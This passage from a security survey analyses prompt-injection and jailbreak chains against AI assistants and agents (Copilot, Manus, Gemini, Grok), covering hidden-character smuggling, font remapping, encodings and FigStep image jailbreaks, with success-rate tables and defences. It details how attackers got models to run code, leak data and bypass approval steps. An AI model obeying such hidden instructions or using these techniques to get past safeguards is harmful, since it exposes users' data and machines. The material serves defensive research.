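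The paper also estimates the danger with a method from car security that combines impact and likelihood. It rates 10 of its 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, and none above medium once five recommended mitigations are in place. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. With the mitigations, the average is about 1.17, just below 1.2, where the label changes from "unlikely" to "moderately likely". The improvement is fragile, because one more point on any factor would return the window attack to high risk. The scores also depend on a judgement that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the guardrails and months of work. Nassi and colleagues did not test this, and Aim Labs had defeated Microsoft's classifier by rewording an email.

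### GitHub Copilot: code execution after a lost approval

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose agent mode can edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. The programmer normally has to approve a command before it runs, but Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a chain in which commands no longer needed approval.

The attacker's text can be in a source code file, a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of a tool. A developer who downloads someone else's project and asks Copilot about it brings the text into Copilot's context. In the demonstration, Copilot followed the injected instructions, and once commands no longer needed approval, the attacker's chosen command ran on the developer's machine. It opened a calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker can start any program. In another test, the hijacked machine connected to a remote control server.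 Rehberger adds that such code could write the same instructions into the developer's other projects and so reach colleagues who download them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel. Three independent discoveries suggest that a capable attacker could have found it too.

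The official description, which Debian's *CVE-2025-53773* repeats, classes the flaw as command injection, a category much older than LLMs. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the catalogue's own record, includes an assessment dated 13 August 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact as total and knew of no exploitation. The severity score assumes that the victim must take some action, in this case letting Copilot read the text.

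The August fix may have been incomplete. In November 2025 a researcher wrote on social media, in a post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, that the fix could be bypassed and that Microsoft had issued another fix under CVE-2025-64660. The post is weak evidence because it is short and gives no technical detail, although it does name a specific second CVE.

A stronger model alone would not have stopped the attack. In tests by GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, reported by The Stack, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted injected text better than the other models but could still be tricked reliably. Stepankin concluded that developers may one day need fewer confirmations but for now have to watch what the model does.

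### Manus: a warning that came after the code had run

Salt Labs' first attack on Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts, failed. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* recounts that when the researchers looked more closely, they found that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it.

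An action the mechanism did not recognise could therefore get through. Salt Labs tried several encodings and chose an obscure way of writing JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, that uses only a handful of different characters and looks like a string of punctuation. The email contained a harmless JavaScript statement written this way.

Manus apparently tried to decode the string to see what it meant. But the string was a working program, and Manus decoded it by executing it on the server where the agent runs. The program produced the expected output, and Manus warned the user about the email only after that.

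Manus therefore detected the attack too late, because it had to run the content to find out what it was. A human analyst makes the same mistake by opening a suspicious file on a work computer. The chain also differs from the others in what it required of the model. EchoLeak needed Copilot to accept an instruction, whereas this attack may have needed Manus only to read its mail.

Salt Labs got code to run in the agent's environment, where the agent handles its users' connected accounts and files, but the test ran only a harmless statement and took no data. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the method no longer works.

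### A browser agent and an emailed login link

An attacker who controls an agent may be able to log in to the victim's accounts instead of stealing documents one at a time. In August 2026, Cybersecurity News (2026) described research by Zenity Labs on agents that operate a web browser. Many websites send people a single-use login link instead of asking for a password. An agent that reads the victim's Gmail can read that link too.

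The chain starts with an injection in content the agent reads. The agent then obtains the login message and runs code in the browser that completes the login, which gives the attacker access to the account. The research covered accounts on X and Anthropic's Claude.ai. With access to a Claude.ai account, an attacker could reach its chat history, uploaded files and any services the victim had connected, such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

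The new link in this chain turns one permission into many. The victim allowed the agent to read email, which other services use to verify identity. A list of the agent's permissions would include the mailbox but not the accounts the agent can reach through it.

### WithSecure: text that survives four models

In the products above, the attacker's text reached the intended model nearly unchanged. Many applications instead pass a request through a series of LLM calls, each rewriting it for the next. Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security company WithSecure, examines this arrangement. The target is Workout Planner, a demonstration program that WithSecure built on GPT-4o to resemble applications it had seen while testing clients' systems.

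A user might ask for a muscle-building plan with three sessions a week. One call rewrites the request in more detail, and another decides which part of the application should handle it. A third call produces the plan as structured data containing only numbers that stand for exercises, sets and repetitions. A final call turns these numbers into a readable summary.

Ordinary injections fail against this sequence, even when one of the model calls complies with them. Capitella sent a standard jailbreak that asked for malicious code, and the rewriting call produced it. The next step required data in a fixed format, so it could not read the answer and stopped with an error. Another injection was lost when the rewriting call turned it into a polite question about home fitness. A tester who sees only the application's final output would record two failures, although the model had complied in full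 with the first injection. Automated scanners that send single prompts and read the replies have the same limitation, so the success rates they report for such applications can be too low.

Capitella's working attack nests the instructions like Russian dolls, with a layer for each call:

1. The outer layer tells the rewriting call to output a given text word for word instead of improving it.
2. That text tells the routing call that only the workout planner is available, so the request goes there whatever it is about.
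3. The planning call produces a normal plan, but adds an extra field to the data, with a sentence of the attacker's choice in it.
4. The summary call reads that sentence as an instruction and writes what the attacker wants.

The order to copy word for word avoids the problem that slowed the OpenClaw worm, whose instructions became vaguer each time an agent paraphrased them. The numeric format should have stopped the attack at the third step, since numbers cannot contain an instruction, but the application accepted data with an extra field.

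So far, the attacker was the user and could embarrass only the application's owner. Capitella then assumed that Workout Planner, like Copilot in Reprompt, accepts a request as part of a web address. A victim who followed a prepared link got a summary containing an image whose address included the victim's name, age, height and weight from their profile. When the browser loaded the image, it sent the profile to the attacker.

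WithSecure published the program for others to practise on, so there was no vendor to notify and no patch. Capitella recommends that developers reject any structured output with unexpected fields or values, and block links and markup in answers that don't need them. The case is useful for its method, but because the target was invented, it can't be used to estimate how many real applications have the same gap.

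### The single control that would have broken each chain

In each of the six main cases, a single control would have stopped the attack as its finders built it, but the attacker would usually have kept some abilities.

| Chain | Control that would have broken it | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image policy that allows no service that forwards requests to outside servers | Put a link in the answer and hope for a click |
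| Reprompt | The check for sensitive data applied to every request | Run prompts in the victim's session |
| Invitation | Confirmation before any device or app acts on a request influenced by outside text | Insert spam or insults into answers |
| GitHub Copilot | An approval step that text in the context cannot affect | Persuade the developer to approve a harmful command |
| Manus | Decoding of email content without executing it | Look for another action that the detector misses |
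| Workout Planner | Rejection of plans with unexpected fields | Spoil the plan itself |

These controls restrict what the application does after the model has read the attacker's text, so they don't have to recognise an injection. Most are ordinary software rules that produce the same result every time. Detectors did worse. Attackers got past Microsoft's by changing the wording and past the one in Manus by changing the encoding. The comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors, though, because attacks that a filter stops usually aren't published, so a collection of successful chains will always contain filters that failed.

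Copilot could also have stopped EchoLeak at the first step by not using mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, as Reddy and Gujral propose. They rate this measure as ineffective against zero-click theft in their table of defences, but write in their text that the attack would fail by design. They ran no experiments, so the table is theoretical. The text is more convincing, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context. However, a sales department works largely with mail from outsiders, so the measure would make Copilot much less useful there. The stricter image policy would inconvenience users very little, but it would not stop the version of the attack that uses a clickable link.

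Blocking a known chain may only lead attackers to try another route. Aim Labs could send the secret out of Microsoft's domain through either a service in Teams or one in SharePoint. If Microsoft had removed only the Teams route, the SharePoint route would still have worked, though the victim would have had to accept an invitation. A check on every request would have caught the plain phrase in Varonis' test, but an attacker could next try disguising the data before sending it. Attackers have less room to adapt Capitella's attack, because a plan that contains only valid numbers has no place for a sentence.

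The mailbox route in the Zenity Labs research would be harder to close. Hiding login messages from the browser agent would prevent this particular takeover, but the agent would first have to distinguish them from all other mail. Websites could help only by requiring something at login that isn't in the mailbox.

The Gemini and GitHub Copilot chains both depend on a person's approval. A Gemini user who has just thanked the assistant for reading out the day's meetings will probably notice a request to open the window, but a developer who approves Copilot's commands all afternoon has to spot the wrong one among many similar ones.

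## Instructions hidden in characters, fonts and encodings

The EchoLeak email contained its instructions in plain words, so an employee who opened it could have read them. Attackers can also write text that shows a person something different from what the model receives. Nearly all software stores text using Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. A font supplies the shape, or glyph, that appears on the screen. When Maria opens an email, she sees the glyphs, but her assistant receives the code points, split into tokens, with no record of how they were displayed.

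### Characters with no visible shape

Unicode has a block of characters called tags that duplicates the English letters, digits and punctuation of ASCII, the older, smaller character set, at much higher code points. Its designers meant tags to label the language of a text invisibly, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Tags are now used mainly to build a few flag emoji. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* quotes a passage of the emoji standard which says that software that does not support tags should display nothing for them. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* traces their use in attacks to 11 January 2024, when the researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated a hidden injection against ChatGPT. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling.

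Zero-width characters control details like whether neighbouring letters join. An attacker can write in binary by using one of them for 0 and another for 1. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a tool that encodes any text with just two invisible characters.

Variation selectors choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain or a coloured check mark. They change nothing on screen after an ordinary letter. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so one selector can represent one byte of hidden text.

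*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gives a harmless example, the instruction "Reply VIOLET", which has 12 characters including the space. Tag encoding turns it into 12 invisible characters by raising each code point by the same amount. In Unicode's hexadecimal notation, R is U+0052 and its tag is U+E0052. Zero-width binary turns the instruction into 96 characters, because it uses eight for each original character. R is 01010010 in binary, and the encoder writes a zero-width space for each 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for each 1.

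Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 that left no visible trace, and warns that some of these may show up in other browsers or editors.

### How often models obey invisible text

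To test whether models act on such text, Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer after the first word of each. A reply counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. In three conditions, the system prompt either gave no hint, named the code points present, or explained the full decoding rules. A fourth condition combined the full rules with hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Each model ran with and without a tool for executing Python code, for a total of 8,308 replies.

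| Model | Obeyed without tools | Obeyed with tools | Zero-width, both tool settings | Tags, both tool settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program to convert the characters, which is easier than recognising them. But the averages overstate the danger from most attackers, because three of the four conditions included a hint in the system prompt, where someone who can only send Maria an email cannot write. When there was no hint, models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time without tools and 0% to 11% of the time with them. With both tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 obeyed instructions hidden in tags every time. Graves therefore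 treats the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode.

When it had tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions hidden in zero-width characters, but almost none hidden in Unicode tag characters. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenizers. A filter that removes tag characters before they reach the model would produce the same pattern.

The order to ignore previous instructions seemed to make Sonnet comply more often (60%, against 44% with neutral wording) and Opus less often (24%, against 32%). The comparison is uneven because that order always came with full decoding rules, while a third of the neutral cases had no hint. The hints alone may therefore explain Sonnet's increase. The drop for Opus is more convincing because it occurred despite the extra hints.

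Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, found much higher obedience without giving the models any hints. Their tool lets teachers use tags to hide instructions in a homework assignment. A chatbot that follows them reminds the student to do their own work and ends its reply with a fixed code. The code exposes a student who hands in the reply unread. By the end of July 2026, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4 and versions 3 to 4 of Claude had included the code in every trial. The latest GPT-5 models never did, probably because OpenAI removes tags from the input. Llama's tokenizer lost the tags, while Qwen2.5-72B received them but did not act on them.

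The two studies disagree most about Claude, and their different tasks probably explain much of the difference. Aiersilan and colleagues asked for a closing code, which can accompany a correct answer, whereas Graves asked for a wrong answer in place of the right one and excluded replies that contained both. Aiersilan and colleagues also based their ratings partly on vendors' statements and other researchers' reports, so the ratings are not purely measurements.

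In August they tested whether a student could counteract the hidden text with a visible request. Without one, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash had included the code in all 18 trials. Telling them to ignore any instructions in the pasted assignment prevented this in 15 of 17 trials. Telling them to output only the answer, with no reminders or closing lines, worked every time on Gemini 3.6 Flash but failed in 11 of 12 trials on the two larger models. Claude Opus 5 responded in a new way, telling the user that the message contained hidden instructions and that it had not acted on them.

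### An invisible jailbreak

Hidden characters can also influence a model without spelling out a message. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) appended 800 to 1,200 variation selectors to harmful questions, which looked unchanged on screen. Their program started with random selectors, altered ten neighbouring ones at a time, and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure". It reused sequences that worked on one question as starting points for others.

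On 50 questions, the attack success rate was 100% for Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, 98% for Llama-2-Chat-7B, and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random selectors achieved between 0% and 28%, so most of the effect came from the search. The method also succeeded in every prompt injection test, where the injected instruction told the model to judge whether a message was spam instead of judging the sentiment of a text. However, that instruction was visible, and only the selectors that got the model to follow it were invisible.

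This attack is less practical than ASCII smuggling. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities, and Gao and colleagues tested only small open models from 2023 and 2024. Software can also detect it easily. Most selectors take up three or four tokens each, so the attack adds roughly 3,000 tokens of invisible text to a one-line question.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case and vendors' responses

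Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how, in early 2024, Rehberger used invisible Unicode tag characters to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The chain began with instructions in an email or shared document that the user asked Copilot about. These instructions made Copilot search for other messages, such as one with a login code, without asking the user. Copilot then rewrote the message it found as tag characters and added them to a link. The link looked short and ordinary, but clicking it sent the invisible text to the attacker's server.

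Microsoft had already stopped an earlier version of the chatbot from loading images automatically, so this chain worked only if the user clicked a link. The tags hid the login code in that link, which made a click more likely because a visible code would look suspicious.

Rehberger first reported only that Copilot could produce invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report within a day as low severity. Microsoft opened a case in February, after Rehberger demonstrated the whole chain with sales figures. The attack had stopped working by July, and Rehberger published it in August. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Copilot no longer seemed to display such links.

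Google declined to act on a similar report in 2025. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes research for the security company FireTail in which a calendar showed an event titled "Meeting." while Gemini read it out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, and it reached Gemini even if the victim had not accepted the invitation. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering".

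Google's position is partly right. Invisible text gives an attacker no extra power over the model, and Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to open a window using an invitation title that anyone could read. But the victim can't notice text that is invisible. A user who checks the calendar sees the real organiser and has no reason to doubt what Gemini says about the rest.

Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) lists Grok and DeepSeek as vulnerable too, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as protected. The homework tests cast doubt on Claude's listing as protected. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports a later test with text hidden behind an emoji. The attack worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

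### Text styled out of sight

Attackers who control the formatting can hide instructions in ordinary letters by making them white on a white background or one pixel high. An assistant that receives only the text gets these letters like any others.

In July 2025 Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, showed that white text in an email could make Gemini's summary tell users that their accounts had been compromised (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw*). The email needed no links, scripts or attachments (Security Boulevard, *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing*, 2025), so it lacked many of the usual signs of phishing.

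Some scientists have hidden white text in their manuscripts to get good reviews from colleagues who use an LLM. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that the machine-learning conference ICLR now classifies this as research misconduct. Aiersilan and colleagues report that the organisers of another conference, ICML, used the same method on reviewers, hiding watermarks in their material to catch those who paste it into an LLM and return the answer.

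Text hidden by styling is easier to detect than invisible characters. It uses the code points of ordinary letters, so a filter can read the instruction, and a program can check for text that matches its background colour or lies off the page.

### Shapes that do not match their codes

The Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a but has a different code point. If an attacker swaps one for the other, a person can still read the word, but a filter that searches for the Latin spelling misses it. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which lookalike letters and other invisible edits degraded machine translation, search engines and detectors of abusive language.

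An altered font allows much larger differences, because the attacker decides which shape belongs to which code. In the common TrueType format, a table in the font file tells the computer where to find each shape:

glyph index = idDelta + code

idDelta is an offset stored in the font. Adding it to a character's code gives the number of the shape to display. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making a "3" look like an "a". The code for "a" is 97 and its offset in their font is 100, so its shape is number 197. The code for "3" is 51, so changing its offset to 146 also gives 197. The screen then shows an "a", but a model still receives a "3". With enough such changes, a line that people read as a copyright notice can contain an instruction to the model. None of the 60 antivirus programs that Xiong and colleagues tried flagged the altered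 fonts.

In one study, hidden text that promoted a company's slogan succeeded in 70% of PDF documents but only 47% of web pages, perhaps because the pages' markup interfered. The researchers also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and hid an instruction to send the attacker an email with personal details found in the chat. When the instruction was direct, the model sent people's names in 50% of tests and their ages in 67%, but never social security or credit card numbers. When the instruction described the email as a backup for the user, the model sent social security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%.

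Li and colleagues used the method to hide an instruction to give a positive review in 898 conference papers, and tested 12 models as reviewers. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised the score of about three-quarters. GPT-5.4 did so for 9.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 9% to 13%, depending on the conference. The wording of the instruction mattered most. Its position also had an effect, but Li and colleagues found that it worked best at the end of a paper, while Xiong and colleagues, in the other font study, found that it worked best at the start of a document.

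The font hides the injection from human readers but makes no difference to a model that receives only extracted text, because the character codes would be the same in any font. These rates therefore show how often each model follows an injection in a document.

The same trick can hide text from the assistant and show it to the user. The security company LayerX built a web page whose code contained harmless video game fan fiction and a passage that looked like random characters. The page's styling hid the fan fiction, and its font displayed the other passage as readable instructions that would have given an attacker control of the user's computer if the user had followed them. In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the threat.

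The assistant receives no instruction from the attacker, so this attack is not a prompt injection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI rejected the report as out of scope, mostly because the user has to carry out the harmful step. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 for the same reason. According to LayerX, only Microsoft fully addressed the issue. The vendors' reason for rejecting the report is weak, because the user had asked the assistant whether to take that step. LayerX's claim that the font compromises every AI system is also too broad, because it tested only assistants that read a page's code without displaying it.

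### Words drawn from characters, and encoded text

ArtPrompt, a jailbreak published in 2024, replaced a telltale word in a forbidden request with a drawing of the word in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of ordinary characters. The model had to work out the word from the drawing. *Art Attack*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that five models' answers to ArtPrompt averaged 3.6 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. The next most harmful method, in which an attacking program refines its prompt over several attempts, averaged 2.67.

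ArtPrompt works only if the model can read the drawing, whereas *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2024) relies on the model failing to read it. The 2024 paper used ASCII drawings to hide abusive language from ten models that were supposed to detect it, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and succeeded every time. Reading ASCII art better would help a model catch the abuse but also help it understand ArtPrompt's drawings, so safety training has to apply to words that the model decodes as well as words it receives. *ArtPerception* (2025) builds on ArtPrompt by first testing how well the target recognises ASCII art. Researchers were still developing the method in late 2025, but the scores from 2024 cannot be applied to current models.

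Reversible encodings such as Base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and ROT13 hide the meaning of a text but leave it visible. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". According to AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an attacker can encode forbidden words in the request to get past an input filter, or ask for an encoded answer to get past an output filter. A filter can decode common schemes before it checks a text, but it has to know the scheme, and attackers can choose obscure ones, such as the unusual form of JavaScript that ran in Manus.

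Encryption makes this even harder. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (August 2026) described an attack in which Grok decrypted the attacker's instructions and then leaked the user's chats and other personal information. The attack still worked at the time of the report, although the researchers had informed xAI in June. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that the method has become less successful against Gemini, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

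### Stripping and normalising characters

The simplest defence against invisible characters is to delete them before the text reaches the model. A related measure, normalisation, replaces unusual characters with plain equivalents, and its most thorough standard form is NFKC. Both measures also damage some legitimate text.

| Measure | What it stops | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Delete tags | ASCII smuggling | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which turn into plain black flags |
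| Delete zero-width characters | Binary codes made from them | Persian and several Indian scripts, and emoji that combine several others, such as families |
| Delete variation selectors | Invisible suffixes and bytes hidden behind an emoji | The choice between plain and coloured symbols |
| Apply NFKC | Full-width and mathematical versions of Latin letters | Superscripts, so that x² becomes x2 |

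trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC normalization does not remove Unicode tag characters. A developer who relies on NFKC alone is therefore still exposed to ASCII smuggling. NFKC also leaves Cyrillic lookalikes unchanged, and catching them requires a list of confusable letters or a rule against mixing alphabets within a word.

Deleting tags can fail because of how a programming language stores text. Java stores each tag as two halves. AWS shows that if an attacker writes the first half twice and then the second half twice, a program that makes one pass through the text removes the complete tag in the middle, and the two outer halves join to form a new one. The remedy is to delete stray halves as well and repeat the process until the text stops changing.

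An English-language email assistant can remove all tag characters with little harm, since this breaks only three flags. Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely because one of the two in Graves' binary code, the zero-width non-joiner, is part of normal Persian spelling. Graves recommends that filters look for the patterns that encodings produce instead of deleting whole categories of characters. A Persian word contains one or two non-joiners between visible letters, whereas encoding "Reply VIOLET" produces an unbroken run of 96 zero-width characters.

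Stripping characters does not stop white text, altered fonts, ASCII art or Base64, which all use ordinary characters. For fonts and styling, LayerX recommends rendering the page, extracting the text a person would see, and comparing it with the text in the code. This would expose the hidden copyright line and the fan fiction page, but it takes more computation than filtering characters. It would not help against a visible instruction, such as the one in the EchoLeak email.

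## Jailbreaks that show the request as plain text in an image

Character filters cannot remove words that appear in a picture. In 2021, OpenAI researchers studying a model called CLIP discovered how strongly such words can affect it. CLIP learns from pictures paired with text and turns every picture or text into a point in the same space. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's point with those of a list of labels and picks the closest label. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note saying "iPod", and a dog for a pizza because of the word "pizza".

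*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing attacks that exploit this. OpenAI named them typographic attacks in *Multimodal neurons* and pointed out that they need only pen and paper. One neuron in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank.

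CLIP had to choose one label from a fixed list, and the picture did contain the word. The finding therefore shows that a written word can outweigh an object in CLIP's choice of label, but it does not show that CLIP failed to detect the apple. It is also not a jailbreak, because CLIP only labels pictures and receives no requests that it could refuse. VLMs, some of which use a version of CLIP as their vision encoder, both read pictures and follow instructions.

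### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) obtained forbidden answers by splitting the request between an image and a typed message. To ask how to fold a paper boat, for example, which is a harmless question, the attacker rewrites it as the heading "Steps to fold a paper boat" and puts it in an image, in large black letters on white, above the numbers 1 to 3 with nothing after them. The attacker then types a message that asks the model to fill in the list, without mentioning its subject. Anyone who can upload a picture can do this, and a script can prepare 50 questions in less than a minute.

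A filter that checks only typed text receives just a request to complete a list. The extended version of the paper, *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), contrasts this attack with prompt injection. Injected text in an image conflicts with the user's request, whereas in FigStep the user is the attacker and the typed message supports the image.

A filter could extract the words from an image with text-recognition software and then check them with a harm classifier. When Gong and colleagues tried this, the software recognised the text in 89% of the images, but one classifier judged only 40% of the extracted texts harmful and another only 30%. This may be partly because three of the ten topics in the test set concern expert advice, which vendors' policies restrict but a general harm classifier is less likely to flag.

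Gong and colleagues attribute the attack's success to how developers built these models. Developers took a language model that had received its safety training on text, attached a vision encoder, and trained the combination to understand pictures. This taught the model what an image means but not which requests in images to refuse. In the paper's words, the visual inputs are "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the language model.

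To test the explanation, they presented 50 questions to three models in several forms:

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| The question in an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| The list in an image, with no typed text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

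The same list worked far better in an image than as typed text, so the image itself contributed. The task of completing a list evidently matters too, because an ordinary question in an image mostly failed, and on LLaVA and CogVLM it did worse than the typed question. If the only problem were that safety training did not cover images, the question should have worked as well. Gong and colleagues suggest that the list task leads the model to continue a text, whereas a direct question is more likely to trigger a refusal.

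They also plotted the models' internal representations of harmless and forbidden questions. In MiniGPT-4, the two kinds formed separate groups when typed and overlapped when shown in images, as the explanation predicts. The conference paper reports a similar pattern for CogVLM, but the extended version reports that the two kinds did not form separate groups in that model in any format.

FigStep's best-known result is an average attack success rate of 82.5% on six open models from 2023, compared with 44.8% for the same questions typed as text. Gong and colleagues tried each of 500 questions five times and counted a success if any attempt produced a forbidden answer. On the smaller set of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA and about 60% of the time on the other two models.

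The average also combines models with very different results. FigStep raised the success rate from 24% to 83% on the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, which had strict safety training. On the version built on Vicuna-13B, which had little safety training, typed questions already succeeded 83% of the time and FigStep added only two percentage points. CogVLM's rise from 8% to 87% overstates the effect on refusals, because it usually responded to typed questions with a statement that the image contained no such information.

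FigStep worked less well on OpenAI's closed models, though still better than typed questions. The success rate rose from 18% with typed questions to 34% with FigStep on GPT-4V, and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had said it used a tool to detect harmful text in images. A variant that split the words across several images reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

### Results on later models

Two studies tested FigStep on newer models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, May 2026) used it as a baseline for its own attacks. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, October 2026) included it in a comparison of four families of attack, with 313 requests and one attempt per request.

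| Model | Study | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October | 0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October | 1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | October | 13% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | October | 29% | not tested |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | October | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | May | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | May | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | May | 11% | 11% |
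| Claude Haiku 4.5 | May | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | May | 37% | 49% |

FigStep has stopped working on some models and still works on others, and neither the vendor nor the size of the model predicts which. The larger Qwen model in the May study was over four times as vulnerable as the smaller one. The most vulnerable model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, writes out its reasoning before it answers, but one example is not enough to conclude that reasoning is the cause. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a study of defences, measured FigStep's success rates without defences at 28% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 15% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 17.5% on Kimi-VL-A3B.

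Retries were correlated, as in the OpenClaw worm tests, so they helped less than independent attempts would have. On Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, four extra attempts did not raise the success rate.

Averaging these rates or reading a trend from them would be wrong because the studies used different requests and counted success differently. For example, when Gong and colleagues typed their questions to the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, it gave forbidden answers to 67% of those on the three expert-advice topics and 5% of the rest. A test set with more expert-advice questions would make the same model look much less safe.

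Reported success rates also depend on the judge. Human reviewers rated FigStep successful on 92% of the questions put to LLaVA, while an automated judge rated it successful on 72%. Azulay and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it gave clear, useful and actionable information. They used the majority vote of three models and took the lowest score when there was no majority. Chen and colleagues found that success rates from another company's judge differed by up to 18 percentage points from those of their main judge.

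Comparing FigStep with typed requests within each study avoids most of these problems. On GPT-4o, Gong and colleagues measured success rates of 28% for typed questions and 48% for FigStep, while Chen and colleagues measured 1.3% and 0%. The typed rate also fell, so easier questions or a more lenient judge may explain much of the earlier study's higher FigStep rate. But FigStep's 20-point advantage over typing had disappeared, which is better evidence of improvement than the drop from 48% to 0%.

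Evidence on models newer than GPT-5.2 is less direct. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tried FigStep in a preliminary test on Qwen3.5-27B but left it out of the main comparison, which covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison did include flowcharts that spell out a harmful request, which succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 67% on Claude Opus 4.8, as scored by an automated judge. Attacks that placed harmful text in images were the most effective overall of those tested. The low success rates for plain FigStep therefore don't show that a model handles text in images safely, since a different layout can still succeed.

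### Cisco's test of font size and distortion

FigStep uses very large letters, but text in a screenshot or photograph may be small, blurred or tilted. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg of Cisco measured how much this matters. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, and gave each one to four VLMs as typed text and as black text on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A neutral typed message told the model to follow the instructions in the image. They used twelve letter sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels.

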